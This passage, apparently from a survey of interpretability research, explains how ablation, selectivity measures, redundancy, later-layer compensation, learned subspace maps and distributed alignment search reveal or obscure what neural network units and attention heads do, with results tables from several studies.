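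These results concern a unit's total effect, not its causal selectivity. If a unit is essential to one of 1,000 equally common classes and irrelevant to the rest, removing it lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Later in 2018, Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy on each class separately and found that removing class-selective units lowered it for particular classes, though not always for the class that activated the unit most. Accuracy on other classes sometimes rose enough to hide these losses in the overall score.

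Morcos and colleagues also removed units in random order. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks that had learned the correct ones. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled photographs, the five that generalised best withstood removal better than the five that generalised worst. The paper describes the fragile networks as more reliant on single directions, but this does not mean that their causal effects are concentrated in few directions. Removing a random unit always harms a network that needs all hundred of its units, but rarely harms one that depends on only one of them. Morcos and colleagues expected memorising networks to be fragile because they use more of their directions.

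Ablation after training has a further limit, which Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, set out to avoid. It shows what happens when a unit disappears from a network that learned to work with it. It cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place, or whether it would have done better without them. They therefore changed the training objective:

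loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 copies of each network at each setting. Penalising selectivity did surprisingly little harm:

| Network and images | Reduction in average selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold | rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold | no significant change |
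| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5-fold | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 20-fold | fell by about 2% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | fell by 0.5% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | fell by about 1% |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest reward tested, and a strong reward reduced ResNet18's accuracy to about 25%. Leavitt and Morcos report in their review of the field that less selective networks were also more robust to natural image corruptions.

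The penalty might have moved selectivity from single units to combinations of units. To check, the researchers searched each layer for the most selective combinations. The highest selectivity they found also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it barely changed. Selectivity may therefore have survived in combinations of units near the output.

The experiment shows that an image classifier can do without much class selectivity in its units. But training under a penalty produces a different network, so an ordinary classifier may still use the selective units it has. Neither study tested selectivity for simpler features, such as edge orientation.

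In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) removed groups of units from four ordinary ImageNet classifiers, using 50 classes for one classifier and eight for the others. For each class and layer, they sorted the units into a four-by-four grid by selectivity for the class and overall activity, with equal numbers of units in each cell. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise the class from the activity of one cell's units. Separately, they set all the units in that cell to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

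The probes did best on cells whose units responded either much more or much less to the class than to others. Removing the cells that responded much less did not affect the network's ability to identify the class. In all four networks, removing the cell with the most selective and most active units did the most damage. Removing one such cell pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places, though no cell pushed "junco", a kind of bird, down by more than 60. In two of the networks, several other cells also mattered.

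Selectivity therefore helps predict causal importance when combined with activity. However, activity may matter partly because of the method, since zeroing a very active unit moves the hidden state further than zeroing a less active one.

### Attention heads chosen by their pattern

The same question applies to attention heads in language models. A head's attention pattern shows which earlier tokens it copies information from. Researchers often look for the heads responsible for a task by finding those with a suitable pattern. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested this procedure on four tasks in three models with about a billion active parameters each: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model.

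One task was the recipient task from the previous section, which uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". Earlier work on GPT-2 had identified "name-mover" heads, which attend to the recipient's name just before the answer, and "S-Inhibition" heads, which attend to the giver's name and reduce its chance of being the answer. In the other tasks, the model had to complete a date range with a later year, continue a sequence such as the days of the week, or recall which of two people lives in which city.

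Xu took the five heads that best fitted a pattern, replaced their output with its average, and measured the change in accuracy. For comparison, Xu did the same to ten random draws of five heads from the same layers. The table gives the change in percentage points, with the average and standard deviation across the random draws in brackets.

| Task and pattern | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
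| Recipient, name-mover | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| Recipient, S-Inhibition | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |
| Later year | −69 (0.0 ± 0.0) | −1 (0.0 ± 0.0) | −5 (0.0 ± 0.1) |
| Next in sequence | −38 (−21.0 ± 29.5) | −81 (−57.5 ± 18.1) | −2 (−21.3 ± 31.7) |

Pythia has the most selective name-mover head of the three models. Just before the model answers, this head attends about 20 times as much to the recipient as to the giver, while the highest ratios in the other two models are four to eight. Yet removing Pythia's five best name-movers did not reduce accuracy, while removing its previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, reduced it by 82 points. Xu's explanation is that earlier heads compute the answer before the name-movers act, so the name-movers' attention pattern reflects the answer without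 producing it.

Comparing the selected heads with more random draws considerably changes how important they appear. In OLMo, the S-Inhibition heads at first seemed infinitely more important than random ones, because the only random set tested had raised accuracy. With ten draws, the ratio was 4.8. The largest ratio, 34 for OLMoE's name-movers, is also fragile because the average loss from removing random heads was only half a point. The difference is safer to report. Removing the name-movers lowered accuracy by 17.5 points more than removing random heads, about 3.4 standard deviations. In the sequence task, OLMo's selected heads were all in the first layer, where removing any five heads does great damage, so the 81-point loss is much weaker evidence of selectivity than it seems.

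Some selected heads even lowered accuracy. In Pythia, removing the five heads that best fitted the pattern for the city task raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of them attended mainly to the first token of the text, which is common among attention heads and has little to do with the task. When Xu excluded heads of this kind and selected five others, removing those lowered accuracy by 16 points. The same exclusion failed in OLMo, where it ruled out several heads that the task needed. Removing heads one at a time distinguished helpful heads from harmful ones more reliably.

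Some causal effects also barely showed up in accuracy. Removing OLMoE's S-Inhibition heads cut the recipient's average lead over the giver from 3.95 logits to 0.95, but the model still usually named the recipient, about as often as before.

Xu concludes that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model share the same main type of head with a similar effect. This slightly overstates the result, because intervening on previous-token heads hurt performance on the city task most in both OLMo (32 points) and OLMoE (38 points). The study also covers only one trained copy of each model. Still, the results give good reason to retest a head's role in each new model, even when its attention pattern looks familiar.

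### Measuring contributions instead of activity

If activity is a poor guide, researchers can instead select units by their estimated effect on the output. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) call their version of this approach CODEC in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. The simplest form of CODEC calculates a unit's contribution as its activity times the gradient, as described in the previous section. A unit with an activity of 10 contributes nothing if the output doesn't depend on it, while a unit with an activity of 2 and a gradient of 3 contributes 6.

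The gradient can vary, so CODEC uses a method called integrated gradients. It moves from a baseline state to the actual one in ten small steps and adds up each unit's contribution along the way. With enough steps, the contributions add up to the total change in the output. Melander and colleagues applied this to 50,000 photographs and the output for the class that the network ranked highest. A sparse autoencoder then found "modes", groups of channels that tend to contribute together. (A channel is one filter's map, which Morcos and colleagues called a unit.)

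For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the researchers found the CODEC contribution mode most closely associated with it and removed that mode's strongest channels from ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. They then did the same with modes computed from activity. Removing fewer channels was enough to eliminate recognition of the target class when the channels were chosen using contribution modes. For "black widow", removing 2% of the channels in a layer greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the strongest channels preserved recognition of the target class but not of the others. Contribution modes also did better than activity-based ones in a vision transformer, an image model built like a language model, though removing them had less effect there than in ResNet-50.

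In every layer tested, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activity was, so many active channels had little influence on a given decision. But across the whole set of photographs, contributions varied along more directions than activity did. Each decision depended on few channels, and these differed from one decision to another. Averaging over many inputs could therefore make a set of concentrated effects look like a single diffuse one.

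The removal tests are stronger evidence than the contribution scores, which are estimates that depend on the baseline. The tests show that choosing units by contribution finds more causally selective groups than choosing them by activity, but a unit with a large contribution may still be replaceable.

### Why removing an important unit can do nothing

Suppose two networks each use two units for a task. The first can do the task with either unit alone, while the second needs both. Each network gets every answer right when it has the units it needs and every answer wrong otherwise. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each network loses when a researcher removes units, and how many it gains when the researcher starts with both off and switches one on.

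| | Remove unit 1 | Remove unit 2 | Remove both | Switch on only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit is enough | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Both units are needed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

In the first row, the units are redundant, as described in the previous section. Removing either one alone has no effect, and the interaction is +100. If both units are needed, each appears to carry the whole effect, so the two single effects add up to twice the total and the interaction is −100. With three interchangeable units, even removing pairs would show nothing, and the effect would appear only after removing all three.

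Integrated gradients instead gives each unit half the credit in both networks if it raises the two units together from 0 to 1. In the first network, all the credit comes from the first half of the path, before the output reaches its maximum, and in the second network it all comes from the second half. The method detects redundant units that single ablations miss, but its final scores are the same whether the units are interchangeable or jointly necessary. Researchers need to ablate combinations of units to distinguish the two cases.

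Redundancy can also make a shared unit look selective. Suppose tasks A and B both use a fact that unit 1 encodes, and unit 2 stores a spare copy that only A can use. Removing unit 1 then harms only B, so unit 1 looks specific to B even though both tasks use it.

Training can encourage such copies. Dropout switches off a random fraction of units at each training step, so the network cannot rely on any one of them. When Morcos and colleagues used dropout on networks that memorised shuffled labels, the trained networks tolerated the removal of about that fraction of their units, but lost accuracy quickly when more were removed. This fits their suggestion that a network makes just enough copies to withstand the dropout used in training.

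Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the usual definition of a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. If two people throw rocks at a bottle and both hit it at once, either rock alone would have broken it, so by this definition neither rock caused it to break. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Similarly, if two neurons in a network can each push a third close to its maximum, removing one makes little difference.

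In a related case, preemption, one component produces the effect and keeps a backup inactive. Removing the backup alone changes nothing, and removing the main component alone shows only the part of its effect that the backup fails to replace. A researcher can find the backup by removing the main component and then retesting the others.

One objection is that causes in a network usually add up, so each still has a measurable effect. Mueller accepts this, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated full simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. Partial redundancy still matters because researchers often discard components whose effects fall below a threshold. Mueller therefore recommends testing components in combination, and switching them on for inputs where they are normally inactive. In the network where either unit is enough, removal fails to detect the units, but switching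 each one on does detect it, as the last column of the table shows.

Xu's results from Pythia show why it is useful to remove heads together as well as separately. Removing the S-Inhibition heads alone lowered the score on the recipient task by 33 points, and removing the name-movers alone raised it by 7. Removing both sets lowered it by 53, an interaction of 27 points (53 − 33 + 7), and the model began to prefer the wrong name on average. Xu interprets this as a redundant pathway in the later layers. However, some of the interaction may come from the scoring. An answer flips only when the wrong name overtakes the right one, so two reductions in the margin between the names can together flip an answer that neither would flip alone, even if the two sets of heads do different things.

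A unit can also clearly affect a later unit without affecting the final output, so a finding of "no effect" applies only to the outcome the researcher measured. Mueller borrows an example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the boulder did not cause the hiker to survive. In a small Pythia model, Mueller studied a feature that helps to continue numbered lists. A search for features that affected the final answer had found this feature but none that fed into it. Mueller then searched for features that affected this one and found a chain from detectors of particular numbers to detectors of increasing sequences.

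### Later layers that compensate

In compensation, later parts of the network change their behaviour after the damage, which distinguishes it from having two copies active at once. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, named it after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that required facts such as which sport a person plays.

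A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. Its total effect is how much that logit falls when a researcher replaces the layer's output with its output on other prompts and lets the rest of the model respond. For most prompts and layers tested, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since the replacement could also disrupt later layers.

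In one example, removing an attention layer made the attention layer two layers later contribute much more to the answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally reduce the logit of the preferred answer, reduced it less after the removal. Together, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers. A layer that directly adds 1 logit would therefore appear to add only about 0.3 in an ablation test. The effect was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the later layers' response.

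The model showed this behaviour even though it was trained without dropout, which researchers had suspected was the cause. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may sometimes damage parts of the network by accident and so favour robust ones, but they have not tested this. They also conclude that a small total effect in the 2018 experiments doesn't show that a component was unimportant in the intact network, so researchers should check what changed in later layers.

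Later layers can also cancel a contribution in an undamaged network. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. The contributions of neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, whereas those of layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or mildly aligned. The pattern was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

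A layer studied in Llama 3.1 8B almost exactly cancels small changes to its input in many directions, so an increase of 1 produces a response of about −1. In other directions, it amplifies the change by about half. Removing a unit whose output lies in a cancelled direction may have little effect, even if no other unit carries the same information, because the next layer would have erased most of that output anyway. Such a unit could still matter, since the next layer can use the information before erasing it.

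Patrawala and colleagues also varied the strength of a layer's output and found that the next layer opposed it more as it grew stronger. When they removed the output completely, the next layer often added something similar to the missing output, especially early in the model. This resembles the Hydra effect, but they caution that a separate mechanism may be responsible and that complete removal puts the model in a state it would not normally reach.

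### Can training make dependence easier to see?

If redundancy hides a network's dependencies, changing how it is trained might expose them. Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, tested this with two small language models, each with six layers and six attention heads per layer. Both used an unusual design that keeps each token's identity separate from information about its context. One was trained using only the final layer's predictions, as is normal for language models. The other was also trained to predict the next token from every earlier layer, which encourages useful computation in each layer rather than only in later ones.

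Kerce set pairs of heads in the same layer to zero and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer.

| Task | Number of test cases | Supervised at every layer | Control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving capital letters | 8 | −11.4% | −2.1% | 5.4 |
| Matching pronouns to gender | 16 | −2.0% | −0.3% | 6.7 |
| Resolving ambiguous pronouns | 50 | +1.15% | +0.05% | 23 |

The paper's claim that ablation effects were 5 to 23 times larger is based on these figures. The ratio of 23 has the weakest support. The two averages behind it have 95% confidence intervals of −0.38% to 3.12% and −0.12% to 0.23%, so neither is clearly different from zero. Both averages are positive, so removing the heads slightly helped, if it had any effect. The standard deviation across cases is more informative. It was 6.32% in the supervised model and 0.63% in the control, so removing the heads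 changed individual answers far more in the supervised model, but in both directions.

The other ratios should also be read with caution. The capital-letter test had only eight cases, and a separate chart in the paper gives effects of −2.7% and −0.7%, a ratio of about four. For gender, the table compares the same pair of heads in both models, but the chart shows that removing a different pair from the control changed the probability by −3.3%, more than the −2.0% in the supervised model. The control evidently relied on other heads for this task, and comparing only the heads that matter in one model makes the other look more redundant than it is.

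The experiment suggests that the training objective can change how much a single ablation reveals, at least in a very small model trained on simple school texts. Kerce also notes a possible drawback, since the redundancy that frustrates researchers may make a network more robust.

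## Does rotating the axes reveal selectivity that neurons hide?

Rotating the axes sometimes reveals selectivity that individual neurons don't show. In some recurrent networks, removing the best sets of neurons that researchers could find damages two tasks almost equally, while removing suitable weighted combinations of neurons damages one task far more than the other. But researchers usually have to search for these combinations, and a search that rewards large effects can find a direction that the network doesn't normally use.

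The earlier example with the hidden state (2, 1, 5) showed that two tasks can look entangled on a network's units but separate on rotated axes. In the simplest case, there are two neurons, and task A depends on the sum of their activations while task B depends on the difference. Task A then lies along the direction (1, 1) and task B along (1, −1). Removing either neuron disturbs both tasks, but removing one of these directions disturbs only the task that depends on it.

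### Why some axes are special

Whether neurons are natural axes for measuring selectivity depends on what the network does with their activations next. If the next step only multiplies the activations by weights and adds them up, rotating the hidden state and changing the weights to undo the rotation leaves the output unchanged, so the neurons are an arbitrary choice of axes. This is approximately true of a language model's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

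The choice of axes matters when the network applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Measured along the rotated axes of the two-neuron example, the same state is (0, 1.41). ReLU would leave this unchanged because it has no negative entries, and rotating back would give (1, −1) again. Because the result depends on which axes ReLU is applied along, researchers call the network's own axes privileged. Training is then more likely to line up features with units, although it may not do so.

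A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so no rotation can give each feature its own axis. For example, a network could fit three features into a plane by placing their directions 120° apart. Removing one direction eliminates its feature, but also lowers the strength of each of the other two from 1 to 0.75. The network can tolerate this overlap if the features rarely occur together.

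Saha and colleagues point out that two tasks can be separable even when a network uses superposition. It could crowd many features for task A into one subspace and many features for task B into a perpendicular subspace. Features for the same task would overlap, but a researcher could still remove all of A's features without affecting B.

### Separating two tasks with a learned map

To look for such subspaces, Saha and colleagues multiply the hidden state *h* by a matrix *Q* and divide the result into three blocks: one for task A, one for task B, and a residual for everything else. They compare three families of matrix:

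- A permutation only reorders the units, so each block is a set of neurons.
- An orthogonal map rotates the hidden state and preserves all lengths and angles.
- An invertible map can also stretch and shear it, within a limit on how unevenly it stretches.

Each family includes the one before it. For instance, a rotation can't place two directions that are 45° apart on separate axes, but a shear can. The most restricted family that separates two tasks therefore indicates how the network arranges them.

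For recurrent networks, which update the same units at every time step, the researchers fitted the matrix together with two simple linear readouts. They adjusted all three until block A alone could produce the right answers to task A, and block B alone could do so for task B. During fitting, they kept the version that did best on an estimate of the final ablation score. They then ran the network on 500 new trials per task while setting one block to zero at every time step.

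They score the result with a double-dissociation index:

DDI = max(min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂), 0)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the drops in accuracy on each task when the researcher removes that task's own subspace, and c₁ and c₂ are the drops on the other task, which should have been spared. The index is positive only if the smaller of s₁ and s₂ exceeds the larger of c₁ and c₂.

In one example, ten networks judged either the motion or the colour of a display, depending on a cue, with an average accuracy of 87.2% on both judgements. Removing the motion subspace lowered accuracy to 50.8% for motion and 83.6% for colour, while removing the colour subspace lowered it to 55.8% for colour and 84.6% for motion. Subtracting the larger unintended loss (3.6 points) from the smaller intended loss (31.4 points) gives an index of 0.28 for these averages. Guessing would be right half the time, so the index could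 hardly have exceeded 0.37.

The main experiment revisits a finding from 2019, when Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on many cognitive tasks at once. They measured how much each unit's activity varied from trial to trial in each task. If V_A and V_B are the two variances, the fractional task variance is

FTV = (V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B)

Yang and colleagues gave each unit a score that is 1 if the unit varies only during task A and −1 if it varies only during task B. The score measures response selectivity, not causal selectivity. In networks with the softplus activation function, whose output is never negative, the units formed specialised clusters. In networks with tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1, they did not, and Yang and colleagues concluded that the tanh networks lacked modular structure.

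Saha and colleagues trained networks with 256 units on 11 such tasks and found the same contrast. They compared a task that requires responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with one that requires reporting the stronger of two stimuli. In the softplus network, 74% of units had an FTV above 0.5 or below −0.5, compared with 30% in the tanh network. Ablation gave these indices:

| Subspaces | Softplus | Tanh |
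|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal map | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, even a learned permutation, which searches for a better set of units than the FTV ranking, reached only 0.08. Rotating the axes revealed a clear double dissociation that no tested set of neurons showed. Tanh, like softplus, acts on each unit separately, which makes the unit axes privileged, but this doesn't guarantee that the units are selective.

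Rotating the axes isn't always enough to reveal selectivity. In the motion-and-colour networks, permutations and rotations both scored close to zero for every subspace size tested, from 2 to 50 dimensions, and only the invertible map separated the tasks. Its index rose until each subspace had about 15 to 20 of the 256 dimensions, then levelled off. The effect was therefore confined to a small part of the hidden state, but not to a single direction. The single axis that best predicted the strength of the motion signal accounted for 77% of its variation, yet removing that axis changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

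Removing the residual block from these networks lowered accuracy on both judgements to about 72%. The two subspaces are separable, but both judgements also depend on this shared block.

### Images and sentences

Saha and colleagues used a different method to look for separable subspaces in image and language models. In Swin-Base, an image model, they tried to separate content (the objects and their layout) from style (texture and colour). They redrew 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings and trained a map to place images with the same content close together in one block and images with the same style close together in another.

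To test the map, they used 100 new photographs, each in 100 new styles, so every image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. They found each image's 99 nearest neighbours in each block. The style ratio in the table compares how often neighbours in the style block and neighbours in the content block shared the image's style. The content ratio makes the same comparison for shared content, and a ratio of 1 means no separation.

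| Map | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Orthogonal | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Invertible | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Most of the other image models gave similar results, but the ResNet family did not. In ResNet-50, both ratios were only about 1.2, even with an invertible map.

The researchers tried to separate syntax from meaning in the language model Pythia 410M. One test was to find the one sentence with the same grammatical template as a given sentence among 70 paraphrases of it. The other was to find the one paraphrase among 70 sentences with the same template but different words. The syntax score is the syntax block's success rate minus the meaning block's, divided by the syntax block's. The meaning score is calculated the same way.

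| Map | Syntax | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Orthogonal | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Invertible | 0.94 | 0.66 |

A rotation achieved most of the separation, and stretching and shearing added little. The meaning test may be the easier of the two, because paraphrases often share words with the original sentence.

Both sets of results come from retrieval rather than ablation, so they show that a linear map can separate the two kinds of information, but not that the model uses them separately. An invertible map can greatly magnify a weak signal that later layers don't use, and in some settings the fitted image maps stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another. Saha and colleagues suggest removing the content subspace to see whether the model stops recognising objects but can still judge textures. Until someone runs that test, the evidence for causal selectivity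 comes from the recurrent networks.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) builds the intervention into the search. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces it with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both 1. The network rotates the pair of inputs by 20°, adds the two resulting numbers, subtracts 1.8, and answers yes if the total is positive.

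Suppose a researcher thinks the network stores each input separately. Given (0, 1), its two neurons have values −0.34 and 0.94, so the total (their sum minus 1.8) is −1.2 and the answer is no. Given (1, 1), the values are 0.60 and 1.28, so the total is 0.08 and the answer is yes. If the first neuron stores the first input, copying that neuron's value from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run should change the answer to yes. But the total becomes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer stays no. If the researcher first rotates both hidden states back by 20°, the coordinates are the inputs themselves. Copying the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), and the answer changes to yes, as predicted.

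In a real network the right rotation is unknown, so DAS learns it. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small program with named variables and chooses many pairs of inputs. For each pair, DAS rotates both hidden states, copies the values of a few coordinates from one to the other, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts the rotation to make the network's outputs match those the program would give if the value of one of its variables had been copied in the same way. The proportion of outputs that match is called interchange intervention accuracy.

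Geiger and colleagues trained a network to judge whether two pairs of items are either both equal or both unequal. DAS found subspaces for "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal" with 100% accuracy. It also scored 100% on a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". However, closer study showed that the subspace for entailment contained separate representations of the two words. Even a perfect score therefore didn't establish whether the subspace represented the relation itself or just the information needed to compute it.

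DAS also requires the researcher to choose the number of coordinates in advance. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents Boundless DAS, a version that learns this number too, and applies it to the language model Alpaca. Boundless DAS gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much of that coordinate to copy.

### Does the search find a pathway or create one?

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue that a swap can succeed by activating a dormant pathway. Their toy network copies a number *x* to its output. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so only the third unit carries *x* to the output. The first unit is disconnected, because it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, because it would affect the output but is always zero.

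Suppose a researcher copies the reading along (1, 1, 0), scaled to length one, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for input 5, even though the swap leaves the third unit unchanged. The direction varies with the input because it includes the disconnected unit, and it affects the output because it includes the dormant one.

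Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small, using the recipient task from the earlier sections. They trained DAS to find one direction for the order of the two names. They searched inside the MLP block of layer 8, which earlier research had found unimportant for this task, and in the residual stream after it. The MLP block has 3,072 units but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected from its output. To test each direction, they removed the part that doesn't affect later computation and repeated the swap.

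| What they swapped | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP state | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

When Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of each direction, the MLP direction lost 71% of its effect, while the residual-stream direction lost only 9%. They regard the MLP direction as an illusion and the residual-stream direction as faithful to the model's computation.

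Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test can reject a genuine direction. In the toy network, they split the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), into a disconnected part and a remainder of (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, rather than 5, so the test would misclassify the third unit's direction as an illusion.

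This calculation depends on leaving the remainder shorter than length one. If the remainder is scaled to length one, as in an ordinary swap along a direction, it becomes (0, 0.89, 0.45) and raises the output all the way to 5. The dormant-pathway direction has the same remainder after scaling, so it passes as well. The test can't distinguish the two directions in the toy network, which has only one output. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP block writes to hundreds of dimensions.

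The reply's broader argument doesn't depend on that calculation. Natural hidden states also vary along disconnected directions, so a direction that describes this variation well will usually have a disconnected part. Wu and colleagues consider this a fact about the network's geometry, not an illusion. Makelov and colleagues note that the labels in the toy network depend on the axes, and that a suitable rotation turns their illusory direction into the faithful one. They add that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

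The two groups also disagree about how to measure success. Wu and colleagues interpret flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the answers right. They argue that a change in the model's relative confidence can look large even when no answer changes. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component that removes half of an answer's lead matters even if it never flips the answer alone.

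When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block, so both groups locate the information about name order in the residual stream. They still disagree about what to call the MLP direction's partial effect. The whole MLP state produces no such effect, which favours Makelov's interpretation.

### Controls on a learned map

Testing on new examples is the most basic control. Wu and colleagues criticise a second experiment by Makelov's group for training and testing a direction on the same pair of facts. But this control can't detect a direction that produces the same artificial shift for every input.

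A second control keeps the search's freedom but removes the structure it is meant to find. For each of the ten motion-and-colour networks, Saha and colleagues generated 100 random maps that stretched the hidden state exactly as much as the learned map but in random directions. They also fitted new maps after shuffling the correct answers.

| Map | Average double-dissociation index |
|---|---|
| Learned from the true answers | 0.261 |
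| Random, with the same stretching | 0.0009 |
| Learned from shuffled answers | 0.010 |

The researchers also tested tasks that should be inseparable. When one of the 11 cognitive tasks differed from another only by an added delay, the best index for any linear map was 0.05 in the softplus network and zero in the tanh network. The method also failed to find separate subspaces for the exact content of a digit image and for which digit it showed, as it should, since the content determines the digit. These controls make it unlikely that the invertible map itself created the double dissociations. For the image models, though, they show only that the models contain separable information.

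For methods like DAS, the most useful comparison is with swapping the whole hidden state, which involves no learning. Swapping only part of the state often has a larger effect than swapping all of it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain this with a simple calculation. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole if the rest has a negative effect.

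Suppose the input changes the hidden state by (1, 0) and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Swapping the whole state changes the output by 1. Swapping only along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes it by 1.207, because this also changes the second coordinate, which the input doesn't affect. Swapping along the perpendicular direction changes the output by −0.207. The larger effect doesn't mean that the direction isolates the variable better.

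Training often selects such directions. DAS commonly uses cross-entropy, an objective that keeps improving as the desired word becomes more probable. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS with this objective on the last hidden state before the output in fourteen models. The median effect for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the effect of swapping the whole state. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the input, its effect was typically within 3% of that target.

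They then tested 18,221 locations inside six small models. With cross-entropy, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 locations, it had an effect even though swapping the whole state had no significant positive effect, alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of changing the entire input.

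Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the ratio of the two effects. They also recommend against treating a learned direction as evidence that the network uses a location if the whole state has no effect there. Comparing the effects would catch the MLP direction in GPT-2. It would also show that the residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, has a larger effect than the whole residual stream. But it would miss the illusory direction in the toy network, whose effect equals the whole state's. The comparison measures only the size of an effect, so it can't establish that the network uses the direction.

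### Neurons, learned features and rotations compared

If neurons hide selectivity, a learned rotation should find variables that a selection of neurons misses. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. In one part, each method must find a variable such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, or the carried 1 in an addition. Some pairs of inputs differ in both the position and the letter of the right answer, so a method must change one variable without changing the other. Swapping the whole hidden state changes both, so it usually does badly on this test.

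The researchers compared DAS with sets of neurons and sets of sparse-autoencoder features, training a mask to choose which neurons or features to swap. The table gives the percentage of swaps that produced the predicted answer, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | Sparse-autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, Gemma-2 2B | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 54 (70) |
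| Answer position, Llama-3.1 8B | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) |
| Answer letter, Gemma-2 2B | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 70 (89) |
| Answer letter, Llama-3.1 8B | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 74 (94) |
| Carried 1, Gemma-2 2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) |
| Carried 1, Llama-3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) |

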